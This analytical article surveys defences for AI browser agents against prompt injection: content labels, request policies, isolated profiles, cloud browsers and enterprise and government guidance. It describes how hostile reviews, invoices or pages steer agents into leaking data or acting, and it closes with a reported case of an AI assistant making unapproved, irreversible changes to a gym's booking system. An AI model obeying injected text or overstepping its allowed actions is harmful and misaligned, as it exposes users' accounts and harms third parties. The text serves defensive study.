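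A real user has to make that judgment without help, and may make it badly after getting used to approving prompts. The 0% attack success rate therefore applies to SPIDES when used by someone who never approves the wrong thing. The code strictly enforces its rules only until it prompts the user, after which protection depends on the user's decision, as with Chrome's check before a banking site.

Longer tasks may need more approvals. Agents revealed a hidden value between one and three times per task on average. Once a revealed value includes untrusted text, every later click on a trusted site needs approval until the task ends. A user who asks an agent to read the reviews, choose a kettle and buy it might have to approve adding it to the cart, opening the checkout and placing the order. Sending the reviews to the isolated model wouldn't automatically avoid this, because the choice of kettle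 would still depend on what strangers wrote. Asking the user is reasonable here, but one prompt at the end showing the kettle and its price would probably be more useful than three along the way.

### Who writes the labels?

Both UCM and SPIDES depend on correct labels. To test what happens when a site makes one labelling mistake, Nikolić and colleagues marked the GitLab element that contained the hostile text as trusted. This left only the model's own resistance to stop the attack, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% they measured for an agent protected only by a written warning.

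Labeling a site takes modest work. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, since one rule can cover every review on a site. But the rules have to be updated as the site changes. SPIDES treats anything unlabeled on a trusted site as trusted and public, so a review box that nobody labeled counts as the site owner's text. If a user lists an email provider as trusted and the provider has added no labels, every message in the mailbox counts as trusted and public. This default reduces the work of labeling, but it would be safer to treat unlabeled content as untrusted and private.

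The list of trusted sites can be wrong too. SPIDES assumes that users have accounts only on listed sites. If someone forgets to list their bank, SPIDES treats their account balance as public and doesn't require Trusted Action for clicks there. If they list a dishonest site, its owner can mark hostile text as trusted. The researchers suggest starting from public databases of reputable sites. A password manager could probably also help, since it already stores a list of sites where its user has accounts.

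Site owners may also have reasons to label dishonestly. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a November 2025 discussion about letting sites mark sensitive or untrusted content. One participant pointed out that a publisher that doesn't want agents reading its articles would be tempted to mark all its content as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another thought that labels which only steer an agent away from content would do little harm. A third replied that such labels could still keep users from information they had asked for. A browser could limit the damage by ignoring any label that marks an advertisement as trusted, but it can't verify whether an article marked as untrusted deserves that label.

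Browser makers have started to offer something similar but weaker. WebMCP, which Google is trying out in Chrome, lets a website give agents named tools, such as one that returns a list of reviews, so that they don't have to click through the page. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to flag any tool that returns text from users or outside sources as untrusted, and to flag tools that book travel or move money so that the browser or agent can ask for confirmation. These flags are hints for the agent to be careful, which makes them a soft boundary, but a browser could use them to hide the text or hold back the action.

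### Labels without the site's help

Most websites won't add labels soon, so researchers have tried to produce them automatically. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the structure of a page with all the text removed, so that hostile text couldn't influence the labels, and asked it to find the parts written by outsiders. It missed almost nothing on Reddit, but the groups of elements it missed made up 8.5% of all groups counted on GitLab and 5.8% on Booking.com. Those misses are too many to guarantee protection, given what a single wrong label did in the GitLab test, but the method could still reduce the number of attacks that reach an agent.

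In Villa and Tan's Prismata, a model judges each button or field. It is given only the user's task, the element's own text and the chain of page sections that contains the element, so a review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% of the untrusted content lay on one of those chains. In the main tests, Prismata cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The agent completed few tasks even without Prismata, so the test is weak evidence of how much performance a more capable agent would lose.

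Iqbal objects that even an honest, careful site owner can't label everything, because third-party advertising and analytics scripts add content after the page loads. The browser attributes most of this content to the site itself (58.7% of third-party elements on 1,270 real pages). Chrome's agent leaves out frames from unrelated origins, but text that a third-party script writes directly into the page would pass that check.

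Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element and shows the model one element at a time, so the text in one can't affect what the agent does with another. The user has to approve any action on third-party content. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner, and even those got no further than a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It trusts what the site's own code delivers, which on many shops and forums would include customers' reviews, so it would misjudge who wrote them. Showing elements separately would still keep a review's text from affecting what the agent does with the checkout button.

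### Rules for requests

Another approach restricts what the agent can ask a website to do, regardless of what prompted the request. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, as Christodorescu and colleagues had suggested, because code can use those messages to distinguish a purchase from a harmless click.

A site that supports ceLLMate publishes a list matching messages to actions, such as viewing the cart or placing an order, along with ready-made policies. When the user asks for a coffee maker from Amazon for under $50, a model reads only that request and selects the policies it needs. In tests, it chose correctly more than 94% of the time. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then blocks every other listed action. A policy can also limit the number of purchases, because an agent allowed to check out carts worth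 under $50 could otherwise check out two at $49 each. If a request is too vague, such as the instruction in LayerX's test to complete whatever task a page sets, ceLLMate gives the agent no access.

Meng and colleagues' system doesn't track whether untrusted text influenced a permitted request, so a hostile review could still steer the agent to the wrong coffee maker if it cost less than $50. SPIDES would detect the influence and ask the user, but it has no way to check whether the price is reasonable. The two could work together, with request rules limiting the size of a purchase and labels showing when untrusted text might have influenced it. Both need websites to publish accurate information about themselves.

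Neither has been tried on the user's own files. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't open local files, and the SPIDES experiments didn't include file upload because the tasks didn't need it. SPIDES already accepts labelled documents from the user, so a CV's label could list the user and one recruitment site as its readers. Once the agent had revealed untrusted text, the Permitted Flow rule would stop it from typing the CV's contents into any other site without approval. The rule hasn't been tested on uploads, where the browser passes on a whole file that the agent may never have opened.

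## Keeping the agent out of the user's logged-in accounts

Labels and request rules are meant to make it safer for an agent to work inside the user's accounts, but most of them need websites to cooperate. A browser maker doesn't need that cooperation to give the agent a browser with none of the user's sessions, extensions or files. The agent still reads hostile pages and may follow their instructions just as often, but it can leak much less.

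In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC post from December 2025, David C passes on a rule that leads to this design. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Someone who comments on Reddit can't open the user's mailbox, so an agent that has read the comment shouldn't be able to open it either.

### Starting with an empty profile

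When a user turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a separate browser profile for the agent. This profile shares no cookies, login state, caches or other site data with the user's regular profile. In the attack on Comet that Brave's researchers published, the user was already signed in to Gmail in the browser the agent was using. With an empty profile, the agent would have reached a sign-in page and found no passcode.

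The separation between profiles is a hard boundary, so the agent can't reach the regular profile's sessions even if hostile text misleads Brave's models. One of those models, like Chrome's critic, checks the agent's planned actions without reading the page. Brave concedes that hostile text could still mislead this checker through the output of the model that did read the page.

Brave chose not to ask for permission site by site because it wanted to avoid prompt fatigue. It needs fewer prompts partly because an agent without access to the user's logged-in accounts can take fewer dangerous actions.

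Brave's suggested tasks include comparing prices, looking for discount codes, filling a shopping cart and checking an article's claims against other sources. Most of these don't require an account. A misled agent could still return a false comparison or type details from the user's request into a malicious form. The agent couldn't check an existing order or answer an email unless the user signed in.

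By May 2026 the feature had moved from Brave's test version to all its release channels, though users still had to switch on an experimental setting.

ChatGPT Atlas let the user choose whether the agent worked logged in or logged out for each task. According to OpenAI, the agent didn't use existing cookies in logged-out mode and didn't log in to any account without the user's specific approval. A user could research a trip logged out and then book it logged in. This was more flexible than a fixed profile, but it relied on the user to pick the safer mode before knowing what the agent would read.

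Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that Atlas's replacement includes a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

### A browser on someone else's computer

The first version of that cloud browser was the strictest of these designs. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described it as limited to public pages. It didn't accept credentials or use a password manager, and tasks stopped at sign-in or payment pages.

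Even so, one of OpenAI's suggested tasks was to track a package using details from a connected email account. The browser had no access to the mailbox, but ChatGPT did through a separate connection, so private emails could still enter the model's context. A hostile tracking page might then have caused the agent to type something from an email into a form.

Gemini Spark's remote browser has the same weakness. Google says Spark uses connected apps, earlier chats and the user's location for its tasks. Running the browser on Google's computers doesn't by itself remove Spark's access to that information.

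Remote browsers also fail at some tasks because websites block them. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a trial of OpenAI's later version, which could sign in. Some sites' security measures prevented the login. On another site, the reviewer had to solve several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep out automated visitors. Once signed in, the agent collected and analyzed the data as requested.

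### Signing in weakens the separation

OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser on August 25, less than seven weeks after announcing it. The user types the login into a secure form, which passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the session then stays available for later tasks until it expires.

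Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the stored cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or second factor. The agent's browser is still separate from the one on the user's computer, but it now has its own logged-in session and can keep working after the user shuts the computer down.

Suppose someone signs in to their accounting software on Monday so that the agent can reconcile invoices. On Thursday they ask it to find a restaurant, and it reads a review that contains malicious instructions. The restaurant search needs no account, but the agent may still be signed in to the accounting software. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it opens a new website, but the accounting site may no longer count as new. OpenAI also requires confirmation for consequential actions such as payments, but an attacker doesn't need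 to make a payment to read invoices.

A single sign-in can also give an agent access to more than its task requires. If a user signs in to Google so that the agent can accept a meeting, the agent usually gets access to Gmail as well. Many other websites let users sign in with a Google account, so the agent may be able to get into those accounts too.

Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says the browser in Claude's desktop app is separate from the user's own but offers to import cookies when it first opens. Anthropic labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and lists them first, which helps people who read the list. But every site starts selected, so anyone who clicks through copies their login sessions for all the listed sites into the agent's browser. Starting with nothing selected would be safer, especially since Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser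 for financial accounts. Anthropic also blocks high-risk sites, so some imported sessions may be unusable.

Claude may also switch from the separate browser to the user's own Chrome, with its existing accounts. If the user's preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells them and continues in the other one. It asks first only if the user named a particular browser in the request.

| Agent's browser | Accounts available | What else a misled agent could use | Tasks lost |
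|---|---|---|---|
| Brave's AI profile | Those the user signs in to there | Public sites and the chat | Account tasks, until the user signs in |
| Atlas, logged-out mode (retired) | Those the user approved | Public sites and the chat | Account tasks, without approval |
| Gemini Spark, user's Chrome | All signed-in sites, subject to Chrome's origin limits | Connected apps and chats | Tasks that must continue when the computer is off |
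| Gemini Spark, remote browser | Those the user signs in to there | Connected apps and chats | Unattended tasks that reach a sign-in page |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, July 2026 | None | Public sites and connected apps | Everything behind a sign-in or payment page |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, with sign-in | Those with a saved session | Public sites and connected apps | Tasks on sites that block it |
| Claude's built-in browser | Those the user imports or signs in to | Public sites and the task's context | Account tasks, until the user signs in or imports cookies |

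Users can restore the separation by clearing the agent's browsing data. OpenAI lets them clear it for one site or all sites, and Brave lets them delete the whole AI profile, which otherwise remains after they close its window. Few people are likely to do this after every task. A browser could delete the profile automatically, but users would then have to sign in again each time. It could instead keep a separate profile for each account.

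### Why files need their own rule

Each browser profile keeps its own cookies and site data, but profiles in the same browser can normally open the same local files. An empty profile alone therefore protects files no better than Browser Use's fresh browser did.

Brave uses a separate rule for files, which bars the agent from any page that doesn't use HTTPS. That should exclude local file addresses and many of the pages that programs serve only to the computer they run on. OpenAI likewise listed Atlas's ban on file access separately from its logged-out mode.

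In OpenAI's newer products, the browser meant for local files does not use the user's Chrome accounts. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the in-app browser for previewing files and the extension for sites such as Gmail and Salesforce. A remote browser keeps the agent away from both the accounts and the files, unless the files reach it through a connected app or an upload.

### Blocking AI browsers at work

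Companies have to make the same choice for thousands of employees, whose accounts often hold other people's data. In December 2025, analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts of the research firm Gartner advised that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

The main reason, according to Techzine's *Gartner warns that AI browsers put security under pressure*, is that software acting inside logged-in sessions gives attackers many more ways in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists mistaken purchases and employees having the browser complete their security training as risks. Neither requires an attacker, so some of Gartner's concerns would remain even if the model resisted every prompt injection.

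According to Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future*, a company could still allow an AI browser if it assessed the AI service behind the browser and found the risk acceptable. The company would then have to warn employees that the service might receive whatever they were viewing.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told companies not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data. Atlas provided no activity logs for companies' monitoring systems and no Atlas-specific site lists. Yet it was on by default for Business plan customers, who had to notice the warning themselves.

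### Allowing agents under company controls

Google argues the opposite for Chrome Enterprise, its business version of Chrome. In August 2026, Berschadski argued that the browser is a good place for agents because it already applies a company's rules to its employees. The paid Premium version extends data-loss prevention to agents. This software looks for sensitive material, such as customers' personal details or financial records, and blocks transfers the company has prohibited.

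Such rules can stop an agent even when the model classifies a transfer as legitimate. They work best on data with a recognizable format, such as card numbers. A paraphrased summary of a confidential plan is harder to detect.

Chrome Enterprise also limits an agent to data that the employee using it may see. This stops the agent from exceeding the employee's rights, but a confused deputy misuses rights it already has. Berschadski suggests letting an agent sign in to several billing platforms and reconcile their invoices. Hostile text in one supplier's invoice would then reach an agent with legitimate access to all the platforms.

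A list of permitted sites would narrow the agent's access to the user's logged-in accounts, and code can check an address against the list without judging the agent's intentions. Perplexity lets companies set such restrictions in Comet. Anthropic lets the owner of a company account turn off Claude's built-in browser, or only its cookie import.

Chrome's work log and history tags can help a company investigate an incident, but investigators still have to work out which of the agent's visits were made for the employee and which for an attacker.

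Google sells these controls, and Berschadski gives no figures for how often they stop a misled agent. But they address part of Gartner's objection, since Gartner worried about products whose default settings put convenience ahead of security.

### Do bans push employees to unmanaged tools?

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a ban futile because AI browsers are already in use throughout companies. If employees respond to a ban by using an agent on a personal device or account, the company can't log the agent's activity or enforce data-loss rules, as it could with an approved tool.

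A company could stop employees from signing in to Atlas with their enterprise accounts, but they could still use it as consumers. The cloud browser is harder to block by restricting what employees install, because they can start it from a phone and sign in to a work account inside it. To prevent that, the company's sign-in system would have to refuse unapproved devices.

But widespread use before a ban is not evidence that the ban drives people to riskier tools. Showing that would require comparing unmanaged use before and after a ban, or between similar companies with different rules. Security Boulevard's argument is an opinion and includes no such comparison. Even a ban that some people evade could reduce the number of company accounts exposed to agents. The risk of evasion is a better reason to offer an approved tool for low-risk work than to allow every tool.

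A ban based on product names can also become outdated. Blocking the installation of Comet doesn't disable auto browse, which was added to a browser that many companies already used, so a company has to control that feature as well.

### What government agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with national cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

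An agent in an employee's everyday browser would often fail that test, because it starts with access to whatever the employee has open. An agent in a separate profile signed in to one unimportant account could pass. The agencies recommend giving agents little access at first, widening it only as evaluations justify, and isolating agents from one another. They also recommend lists of approved tools, data-loss controls designed for agents, and logs that the agents cannot alter.

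Their advice on permissions also applies to saved sessions. They warn that if software checks an agent's permission only once, an attacker can exploit that approval after circumstances have changed. A session left open after the agent handles invoices on Monday creates a similar danger when the agent searches for restaurants on Thursday. Consistent with this advice, TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* advises IT teams replacing Atlas to limit an agent to the accounts and pages each task needs.

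The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler process may carry less risk. The NCSC post says a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of injection.

Restricting an agent to the right account doesn't guarantee that it will behave well there. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it couldn't undo. The agency attributed this to an agent pursuing its user's goal in an unintended way. The task required access to the booking system, so an empty profile would not have prevented the changes, and the gym's own software needed to refuse them.
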